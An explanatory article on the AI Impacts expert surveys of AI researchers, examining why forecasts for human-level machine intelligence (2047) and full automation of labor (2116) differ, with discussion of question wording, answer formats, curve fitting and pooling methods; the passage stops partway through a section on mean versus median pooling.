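# How question wording changes expert forecasts of human-level AI

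## The surveys and their two questions

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks artificial intelligence researchers when machines will outperform people and what may follow. AI Impacts has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labor (FAOL). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

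The two dates are 69 years apart. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) call this gap surprising in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* because the two milestones look so alike, and they write that they do not know what explains it.

The date someone cites from the survey depends on which question they choose. The year 2047 falls within the careers of people starting work now, while almost no adult alive today will see 2116. An assessment of pension or education policy could reach opposite conclusions from the two dates, even though each accurately summarizes the answers that several hundred or more researchers gave in the same month. The news site PYMNTS put only the earlier date in its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. That headline is not false, but one with 2116 would have represented the experts' views about as well.

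Both dates come from probability forecasts over years. Someone might give a new metro line a 10% chance of opening by 2030, a 50% chance by 2033 and a 90% chance by 2045. A curve drawn through those points crosses 50% in 2033, which is the 50% date. The forecaster still thinks the opening could quite possibly come a decade later, so the 50% date is not a prediction that the line will open in 2033. ESPAI respondents each supply three such points. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's points and averages the curves for each question into a pooled forecast. The pooled forecasts reach 50% in 2047 and 2116, though the question format and the choice of curve both affect these dates. A 50% date alone doesn't show how unsure each researcher was or how much the researchers disagreed.

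### Who answers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents to the surveys in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts finds respondents by writing to people who recently published at leading venues for AI research. Before 2023 it used two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Adding these venues seems to have changed the forecasts little. Researchers from the two original venues and those from the new ones differed by about three months in their 50% date for HLMI and by about six years for FAOL.

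For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people contacted, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered a reward to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered the reward responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50, or a donation of that value, for completing a survey with an estimated median length of 16 minutes.

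The 15% response rate is within the usual range for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but mailings to more than 20,000 people could expect a rate closer to 10%. A normal response rate does not show that the people who answered resemble those who did not. The main worry about ESPAI is that researchers who fear advanced AI answer more readily than colleagues who find the subject silly, which would inflate the survey's estimates of risk and perhaps make its forecast dates earlier.

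Grace replied to this worry in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it, so the questions about human extinction did not drive many away. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably respond more often than others, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much, since only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole sample. Grace concedes that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests that one way to measure what remains would be to pay some people far more than $50.

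The reply is strongest on the extinction estimate, which critics had attacked, and has weaker evidence on dates. The team compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found some differences. For example, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Most of these traits had no statistically significant link with people's answers about HLMI, but region did. People in Asia responded somewhat less often, and respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a fuller sample might have produced a slightly earlier date. Respondents could also have differed from non-respondents in opinions that public records don't show, and the size of any such bias is unknown.

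### Who gets which question

The worry about participation matters much less for the gap itself, because AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random. When a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of two headache pills each patient gets, the two groups are alike on average in age, general health and headache severity. If one group recovers much faster, the likely cause is the pill.

ESPAI randomly assigned some respondents to the HLMI question and others to the FAOL question. The 2023 forecasts rest on 1,714 usable answers to the first and 774 to the second. The team deliberately assigned more respondents to questions where it thought importance or the need for precision called for them, according to the preprint of the 2023 results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

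The two groups therefore share whatever slant the sample has. A surplus of AI enthusiasts would tend to make both dates earlier, but would not by itself set them seven decades apart. Two random groups could differ in outlook by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the 50% dates were more than sixty years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Selective skipping is also unlikely to explain much of the gap. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question, which was about automating the job of AI researcher. So the gap very probably comes from something about the questions, including the material around them.

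Similar groups of researchers gave very different answers to two similar questions, but each researcher received only one of the questions. The survey is therefore not evidence that individual AI researchers contradict themselves. A researcher who saw both questions side by side might well have given answers closer together than 2047 and 2116.

### What the two questions say

The HLMI question describes a time when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The FAOL question first defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers. It then defines full automation of labor as the point when all occupations are fully automatable. In other words, whichever occupation someone picks, machines "could be built to carry out the task" at lower cost than people and do it better.

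Both questions require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, without human help. They also exempt work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes after several questions about particular jobs, while the HLMI question does not.

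Read literally, the definitions make the order of the dates odd. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, making incisions, deciding what to do when a patient starts to bleed, and talking to the family. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do each of these, and it is hard to see what part of the job a human would still do better. HLMI therefore seems either to imply FAOL or to bring it very close, as Grace and colleagues also argue. The FAOL wording even uses "task" to describe an occupation. It also requires only that machines "could be built," which is if anything a weaker condition than that they "can accomplish" the work. On this reading, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or only a little later. One can resist this conclusion by arguing that an occupation is more than the tasks within it, or that respondents had a narrower set of tasks in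 mind than the word "every" allows.

Both ESPAI questions instruct respondents to forecast when machines could feasibly do the work, not when they will be adopted. Suppose that in 2035 a company can build a truck that drives itself more safely and cheaply than any human driver, but insurers, unions and lawmakers keep people behind the wheel until 2050. The date that fits the instruction is 2035. So 2047 is not a forecast of mass unemployment, nor is 2116 a forecast of the year the last human worker stops working. Citing either date as the year by which experts expect machines to "replace all workers" misdescribes the event, even if the year is correct. It is less certain whether respondents themselves followed the instruction.

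In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic. They asked whether people disagree about the economic future because they disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how those abilities will change the economy. The two groups disagreed widely about ability. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. The groups were much closer on how AI's abilities would affect the economy. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and to a similar degree. Combining ability and economic effects in one question would have hidden this pattern.

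### Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when people answer the same question differently because its wording has changed. In the standard example, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safe program would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 people would die under the safe program, which is the same outcome, only 22% preferred it.

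Wording can affect numerical forecasts too. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The much lower estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying by lightning, and who gave their answers as "1 in X." Grace notes in the FAQ that this result is extreme and, as far as Grace knows, has been observed only once. AI researchers are also more used to numbers than most people. Still, smaller effects have appeared in ESPAI from the start, and AI Impacts words several of the survey's questions differently for different random groups so that readers can see how much the wording matters.

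If the HLMI and FAOL questions describe the same event, their answers ought to agree, and the gap between them is a framing effect. That would be a reason not to trust either date very far. If respondents took the questions to describe two events, the gap may be a real forecast that one will come long after the other. Grace and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and users of the survey should not assume either one.

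### Steps for a careful user

Someone who wants to cite these surveys, or to judge another person's citation, can work through the following steps.

1. Read the full wording of the question behind the date, and note whether it is about tasks or occupations, and about feasibility or adoption.
2. Collect the dates for both questions from every available survey year, with the 10% dates as well as the 50% dates.
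3. Check how the answer format and the method of combining answers affect the date.
4. Test the proposed explanations for the gap against the evidence for each.
5. Compare ESPAI with other surveys, after checking how each one defines its milestone, since some use the same label for a different event.
6. Decide how much of the disagreement is about the meaning of the words and how much would remain if everyone had the same event in mind.
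7. Check earlier forecasts against what AI systems have since done.
8. Report the result with the question, the survey year and the spread of the forecast, and give both dates wherever the choice between them would change the conclusion.

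## Collecting the dates from each survey

The table below gives the HLMI and FAOL dates from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, which Grace and colleagues compare in their 2025 journal article. The numbers in brackets are how many years away each date was when the researchers answered. AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey later, in a separate report.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
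| Respondents in all | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| HLMI, 10% date | 2025 (9) | 2029 (7) | 2027 (4) |
| FAOL, 10% date | 2036 (20) | 2050 (28) | 2037 (14) |
| Years between the 10% dates | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| HLMI, 50% date | 2061 (45) | 2060 (38) | 2047 (24) |
| FAOL, 50% date | 2136 (120) | 2164 (142) | 2116 (93) |
| Years between the 50% dates (the gap) | 75 | 104 | 69 |

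The 2016 answer counts include every response. For the later surveys, the team first removed unusable answers, such as those in which the chance of reaching a milestone fell as the years went by.

The three surveys are similar enough to compare directly. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all of its questions were identical to those of 2016, and AI Impacts kept them nearly the same in 2023. The wider set of venues that year made little difference.

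### Why published dates differ slightly

A cited date may differ from the one in the table by a year or two, often because AI Impacts has published slightly different figures for the same survey.

Publications differ on the 50% date for HLMI in the 2022 survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave it as 37 years away, or 2059, and left out the FAOL forecast. Later publications give 2060. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues attribute the shift to small changes in their code and better data cleaning. Either date can be cited for the 2022 survey alone, but 2060 is better for a comparison with 2023 because it reflects the later code and cleaning.

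The 2016 survey's date for FAOL also varies within a single journal article, which gives 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table near the end. The earlier date may come from rounding a wait of 122 years to 120. A source that puts FAOL "122 years" after the 2016 survey matches the later date. Using 2138 would make the 2016 gap 77 years instead of 75.

The preprint says that all but four of 39 narrower tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, but then lists six exceptions. The journal article corrects this count to "all but six."

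### What held steady and what moved

In all three surveys, FAOL came later than HLMI at both the 10% and 50% points, and the 50% dates were 69 to 104 years apart. AI Impacts wrote of the 2023 results that the two questions had received very different answers "as always."

The dates were less steady. The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. The FAOL date moved 28 years further into the future in 2022, then came forward by 48 years in 2023. Someone who looked only at FAOL would have concluded in 2022 that researchers were becoming more doubtful about automation, and a year later that they were becoming less doubtful.

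Calendar dates are a better guide than years remaining when comparing surveys, because the number of years remaining falls as time passes even if the forecast date stays the same. In 2022 Grace wrote that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only about two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059.

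The number of years remaining is more useful for judging the size of the gap. Researchers put FAOL 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, 3.7 times in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. The 2023 gap is the smallest of the three in years but the largest in proportion to the wait for HLMI, so the fall from 104 years to 69 doesn't show that the two forecasts are converging.

The FAOL date varies widely partly because the forecast probability rises slowly. In the 2023 survey, the pooled chance of HLMI rose from 10% to 50% over 20 years, or about two percentage points a year. The chance of FAOL took 79 years to rise by the same amount, or about half a point a year. If every respondent gave probabilities five percentage points higher, the HLMI date would move two or three years earlier and the FAOL date about ten.

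Between 2022 and 2023, opinion seems to have shifted by a similar amount on both questions, even though the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. A straight line between the 10% and 50% points of the 2022 forecasts implies about a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047 and about the same chance of FAOL by 2116. In the 2023 survey, both chances were 50%. The 33% figures are rough because the real curves are not straight.

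### The 10% dates

The 10% dates may matter more than the 50% dates to someone who wants to prepare for an early arrival. In the 2023 survey, the 10% dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

The dates for HLMI and FAOL are only ten years apart at the 10% point, compared with 69 at the 50% point, mainly because both 10% dates are close to the survey. Proportionally, the two groups of researchers seem to have disagreed about as much over the near future as over the distant one. At the 10% point, HLMI was four years away and FAOL was fourteen, so the wait for FAOL was 3.5 times as long, close to the 3.9 times at the 50% point. The first ratio is imprecise because the dates are given in whole years.

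Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% dates came forward by 14 years for HLMI and 20 for FAOL, while the 10% dates moved slightly later, from 2025 to 2027 for HLMI and from 2036 to 2037 for FAOL. Some of this delay was bound to happen, because the 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and seven of those years had passed without it by the 2023 survey. The claim that researchers "now expect human-level AI sooner" therefore describes their 50% dates better than their 10% dates.

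### Was the shift between 2022 and 2023 real?

Grace and colleagues tested whether the changes between 2022 and 2023 could be due to chance. Among respondents who had been given fixed probabilities and asked for a number of years for each, they compared the answers for a 50% chance. Some researchers had answered "never," which the team recorded as 100 million years. Because a single answer of that size would greatly distort an ordinary average, the team used Yuen's test, which drops the highest and lowest answers in each group before comparing the averages.

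The next table gives the results for HLMI, FAOL and the occupations in the survey. The first column of numbers shows how much shorter the average wait was in 2023. The confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that change. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if opinion had not changed.

| Milestone | Fall in the wait (years) | Confidence interval | p-value |
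|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 | 0.0001 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | 0.005 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | 0.007 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | 0.04 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | 0.006 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Occupation the respondent expected to be among the last | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | 0.03 |

About a year of each fall comes from the time between the surveys. Even so, the change for HLMI is very unlikely to be due to chance. The change for FAOL is probably real too, but its size is uncertain because falls of 13 and 62 years would both fit the data. The 48-year fall in the pooled date therefore deserves less weight than its size suggests.

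The team ran the same test on 39 milestones, including 32 narrow tasks such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. With that many tests, about two would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if no opinions had changed. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0013, which HLMI meets and FAOL does not. That standard is arguably too strict for FAOL, since it was one of the survey's main questions and not a result picked out afterward. The tests do not cover the 28-year move in the opposite direction between 2016 and 2022. That move is based on 97 answers in one survey and 202 in the other, and could easily be noise.

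Forecasts for the narrow tasks changed far less. Their 50% dates moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Only seven of the 32 changes were significant at the 0.05 level. Researchers expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so there was less room for the dates to move. But what researchers expected AI to do in the next few years did not shift nearly as much as their HLMI and FAOL dates.

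### Forecasts for particular occupations

Before the FAOL question, respondents gave forecasts for four particular jobs. Grace and colleagues chart these forecasts in order of their 50% dates, among tasks whose dates they also give as numbers. Retail salesperson came first, followed by truck driver about 12 years after the 2023 survey, around 2035. Surgeon came after a task that researchers put 27 years away, so after 2050. AI researcher came later still, but before the 2116 date for all occupations.

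The surgeon forecast is hard to reconcile with the HLMI date. One group of researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047. Another group, which AI Impacts randomly selected from the same pool, did not expect an even chance for surgeons' work alone until after 2050. The groups had therefore diverged before anyone reached the question about all occupations, so that question's wording cannot explain the whole gap.

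All four pooled dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the test found essentially no change in the wait for truck drivers. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 expected the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later than researchers in 2016 had, and only the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. Most of the narrow-task forecasts that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had also moved later, with 15 moving later and three earlier. So the earlier HLMI date does not reflect a general belief that everything will happen sooner than people thought in 2016.

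Respondents also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common choices in 2023 were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), so many of the AI researchers chose work close to their own.

The 2023 survey also allows a cruder estimate that uses neither question. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered half the distance in ten years would need ten more at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak evidence for the earlier date. As Grace and colleagues point out, no one knows how many areas of AI would have to reach human level before machines could do every task, and most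 respondents thought that progress in their area had been speeding up.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts has since published the results from the 1,580 researchers who answered in 2024. The report's subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought," suggests that at least some dates have moved earlier again, but it doesn't specify which milestone moved or by how much. The dates from the two questions have moved in different directions before, so anyone extending the table to 2024 should take both dates from the report itself, along with the number of answers to each question, and check whether the wording changed.

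AI Impacts also calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right by number of respondents, since the 2023 survey had about 1,200 more.

The 2024 results were slow to appear, and AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one and cites its dates of 2047 and 2116. That was reasonable at the time, but a document that now presents 2047 as the latest view of AI researchers is out of date. The same work also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording.

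These delays are a reason to cite the year researchers answered as well as the year of publication. The journal article with the 2047 date appeared in October 2025, but its respondents answered in October 2023. The 2024 forecasts are newer, but they also don't account for developments in AI since that year.

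## Checking how answer format and calculation move the date

AI Impacts calculated the dates 2047 and 2116 from more than seven thousand numbers that researchers entered in a questionnaire. The team had to choose how to ask for a forecast, how to turn three answers into a curve, and how to combine the curves of people who disagreed. Some of these choices hardly affect the dates, while others can move a date by decades.

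### From three answers to a date

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two formats for every forecast in the survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years it will take for an event to reach a given probability. For example, AI Impacts (2022) asked how many years they expected to pass before there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. In the fixed-years format, respondents are given numbers of years and estimate probabilities, such as the chance that HLMI exists in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats produce three pairs of a year and a probability.

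AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves common in the study of waiting times. Every gamma curve starts at zero, rises and levels off at 100%. Two numbers control it. A higher shape, k, gives a longer flat stretch before the rise, and a higher scale, θ, stretches the whole curve over more years. The probability that the milestone has arrived within t years is

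F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) × θ^k)] × ∫ from 0 to t of s^(k−1) × e^(−s/θ) ds

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at exactly 100%. With a shape of 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. If the respondent gave probabilities p1, p2 and p3 for the years t1, t2 and t3, the best curve is the one with the smallest value of

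[p1 − F(t1)]² + [p2 − F(t2)]² + [p3 − F(t3)]²

To pool n respondents, AI Impacts averages the heights of their curves at every year:

P(t) = [F1(t) + F2(t) + … + Fn(t)] / n

The 50% date is the year when P(t) reaches 0.5. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used this method for the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts kept it for the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Averaging probabilities also keeps the "never" answers from dominating the average. With each of them counted as 100 million years, the plain average of the 2023 answers for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. In the pooled curve, a "never" answer adds almost nothing to the probability for any year in the next few centuries, whether it is recorded as one million or 100 million years. This is presumably why Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the number used.

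### An invented example

Suppose ten researchers forecast the same milestone, each with a gamma curve of shape 2. Some put the 50% date 15 years away, and the rest put it 200 years away. A shape-2 gamma curve reaches 50% at about 1.68 times its scale, θ, so θ is about 8.9 years for the early group and 119 years for the late group.

If six of the ten are early, the pooled date is about 28 years away. By then the early curves have reached 82% and the late ones 2%, so the pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.50. If only four are early, they can contribute at most 40 percentage points, so the pooled curve doesn't reach 50% until year 87, when the late group has contributed the other 10 points.

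| Respondents | 10% date | 50% date | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 early, 4 late | 6.5 years | 28 years | 61% |
| 5 early, 5 late | 7.3 years | 42 years | 52% |
| 4 early, 6 late | 8.5 years | 87 years | 43% |

Two of the ten people changed sides, and the 50% date moved by almost six decades. Two pooled forecasts can therefore differ greatly even when most people gave the same answers. A pooled date can also be far from everyone's own forecast. In the example, nobody has a 50% date near 42 or 87 years away.

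The other columns change far less. The chance within 50 years falls by 18 percentage points, which is a fairer measure of how much opinion has shifted. The 10% date moves by only two years because the early group accounts for nearly all of the first ten percentage points. For the same reason, a pooled 10% date can reflect the views of a minority.

### The answers before any processing

The researchers' original answers show whether what happened in the example also happened in the survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, listed the 2023 answers to each question before any curve fitting. AI Impacts hosts the reanalysis on its website and recommends it in a short post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

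The table gives the median answer to each question. The numbers in brackets are the 15th and 85th percentiles, so about 70% of answers fall between them.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-probabilities format** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
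| **Fixed-years format** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% (10% to 95%) | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% (0% to 60%) |

These answers show that the calculation did not create the gap. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents asked about HLMI expected an even chance of it within 50 years, while at least half of those asked about FAOL put an even chance 70 or more years away. The difference between the questions therefore comes from answers across most of the sample, not from a few respondents.

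The median answers for a 50% chance put HLMI and FAOL 50 years apart, compared with 69 years in the pooled forecasts. The medians also appear steadier over time. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answers in the same format were 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL, which is also a gap of 50 years. The dates they imply both moved 13 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. This exact match probably overstates the stability a little, because respondents favor round numbers and the median therefore moves in jumps. The 2017 paper also gives the 2016 median for FAOL as 100 years instead of 90. Even so, the method of pooling seems to account for much of the large swings in the pooled FAOL date.

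The unprocessed answers also show that, as in the invented example, a minority of researchers with early dates supplies most of the first ten percentage points of the pooled FAOL forecast. The pooled curve reaches 10% in 2037, 14 years after the survey. But the median researcher in the fixed-probabilities format put a 10% chance of FAOL 40 years away, and the median researcher in the fixed-years format gave it only a 2% chance within 20 years. The HLMI forecast doesn't have this conflict, since the pooled 10% date was four years away and the median answer was five.

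### Where the answers stop and the curve continues

In the fixed-years format, AI Impacts asked about dates up to 40 years away for HLMI and up to 50 years away for FAOL. The difference began as a mistake in the 2016 survey, and the team kept it so that later surveys would match it.

The HLMI date falls within the period that respondents considered. In the fixed-years format, they gave an average probability of 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40 years. A straight line between those two averages crosses 50% after about 35 years, close to the 34 years that the gamma curves give.

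For FAOL, the average probability in this format was only 24.7% after 50 years, the latest point respondents were asked about. The published 50% date is 93 years away, so for about half of the sample, the last four decades come entirely from the fitted curves. The date has some direct support because respondents in the fixed-probabilities format named distant years themselves. But the FAOL date is much less well supported than the HLMI date, even before accounting for the smaller number of answers.

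For a respondent who gave the median FAOL answers of 0%, 2% and 10%, the best-fitting gamma curve has a shape of about 2 and reaches 50% in roughly 150 years, although the respondent gave no probability for any year beyond the fiftieth. A curve that levels off at 40%, and so never reaches 50%, fits almost as well, giving 0.7%, 2.3% and 10% for the same three years. Someone who gave these answers could expect full automation in the 22nd century or think it will probably never happen.

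Fitting a gamma distribution assumes that FAOL will eventually happen, because every gamma curve approaches 100% over time. If some respondents seriously doubt that FAOL will ever be possible, the method gives them a 50% date that they don't hold, and the pooled date comes out too early. For respondents who expect slow progress followed by a sudden breakthrough, the estimated date could instead be too late. Adamczewski points out that earlier analyses never justified using the gamma distribution, and knows of no strong argument for any particular family of curves.

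The problem is worse at higher probabilities. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the pooled chance of FAOL did not reach 80% until 2843. That date is mostly due to people with very late dates or none at all, whose curves the method must still bring up to 100%. It is unlikely to reflect anyone's considered opinion about the 29th century.

### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

The format of the question can double the forecast time until HLMI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2057 (34 years away) in the fixed-years format and in 2040 (17 years away) in the fixed-probabilities format. A separate random group of more than 800 people answered in each format, and both groups had read the same definition. Grace and colleagues weight the two formats equally to get the published date of 2047, because they do not know which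 format is more accurate.

A consistent forecaster would give the same curve in either format. For example, someone who expects an even chance in 20 years would answer 50% when asked for the probability at 20 years. But in 2023, the median answer was 20 years when the question asked for the date of an even chance, and 30% when it asked for the probability at 20 years.

The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016. AI Impacts found that respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said in 40 years, while those asked how likely it was within 40 years said 30%. The team had already seen this effect when it tested many of the questions on paid online workers. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format again produced later forecasts in 2022 and 2023, and the pattern holds for many questions besides those about HLMI. When asked about retail salespeople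 in 2023, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents expected a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objects that no statistical analysis supported the format difference in the 2016 survey. This seems to overlook a regression in the supplement to the 2017 paper, which estimated the effect of format on HLMI forecasts while controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities format forecast waits about 29% shorter, with a p-value of 0.044. That is modest evidence on its own, and an effect close to zero would also fit the data. The effect also has the same direction in three surveys and across many milestones, which is stronger evidence.

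No one has shown why the two formats produce different dates. In the fixed-probabilities format, being asked when the chance will reach 90% may lead people to give earlier dates, because the question implies that it will get that high. Someone who doubts this has to write "never" or a huge number, but can comfortably enter 0% in the fixed-years format. Alternatively, people asked about a particular year may hesitate to give it a high probability. Both explanations fit the observed pattern, but they don't show which set of dates is closer to the truth.

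The format effect cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts split respondents evenly between the formats for both questions. The gap also appears within each format. In the fixed-years format, for example, respondents gave a median chance of 30% to HLMI within 20 years and 2% to FAOL.

Format matters when comparing ESPAI with other surveys. Grace and colleagues note that other recent surveys had used fixed probabilities, so the 2023 survey's date of 2040 is a better match for those than 2047. AI Impacts made this adjustment in 2016, when it compared earlier surveys with 2057, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format, rather than with the pooled date of 2061.

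### Larger effects and a third method

A doubling is hard to compare with the shift of nearly six orders of magnitude in the Karger study of existential risk, because estimates of rare events can vary much more than forecasts in years. Most people have little feel for the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in ten million. ESPAI's own answers can look almost as unstable when expressed as ratios of small probabilities. In the 2016 fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a factor of a thousand.

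The Karger comparison also changed both the response scale and the examples of rare events, so the scale may have caused most of the shift or only part of it. AI Impacts' comparison of two formats is a cleaner test of the effect of format because the definition and the surrounding material stayed the same.

In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked about extinction with three different wordings and got medians of 5% or 10%, which is somewhat reassuring. But all three questions asked for a percentage, so they do not show how the same researchers would have answered on a "1 in X" scale. The Karger result is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities in such surveys, but it is weaker evidence against a date at which researchers see even odds.

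AI Impacts had expected that wording might bias the answers, so the survey includes a third method, projecting from past progress in each respondent's own area of AI. The economist Robin Hanson had used this approach earlier and found that it suggested much longer waits than direct questions. It did not in ESPAI, where the 2023 projection of 19 years is between the 17 and 34 years that the two formats gave for HLMI.

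Even the 19-year estimate depends on whether the team subtracted the years respondents had already worked. The formula that Grace and colleagues print divides the years a respondent has worked by the percentage of progress made, then multiplies by 100. For an area that has covered half the distance in ten years, this gives the total of 20 years rather than the ten remaining. If the team did not subtract the years already worked, 19 years is too long, probably by about five years, the median time respondents had worked in their area. Correcting this would move the estimate further from the FAOL date.

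### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski changed AI Impacts' analysis of the 2023 survey in four ways: using more flexible curves, pooling by the median, showing how far individual forecasts differ, and combining HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast. Adamczewski rated each change by its effect and by confidence that it is an improvement, and the ratings vary widely.

The change of curve matters least. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data in the fixed-probabilities format. This is partly because the squared-error formula treats a miss of five percentage points the same at every probability, even though moving from 99% to 94% multiplies the chance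 of being wrong by six and moving from 50% to 45% raises it by only a tenth.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points. The new curves belong to a commercial product that Adamczewski developed. The fitted curves are public, but the full mathematics is not. The pooled forecast hardly changed. The worst gamma fits missed the 10% or 90% point but never the 50% point, so anyone who cites only a 50% date can safely ignore this issue.

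#### Mean or median

Pooling by the median has a larger effect. For each year, AI Impacts takes the average of everyone's probabilities, while Adamczewski takes the middle one. The median gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability.

Averages do not have this property. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an online reissue of a 2016 book chapter by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports an earlier survey of AI experts that they ran in 2012 and 2013. The median year for a 50% chance of their milestone was 2040. The mean of the same answers was 2081, four decades later, because a few experts gave very late years.

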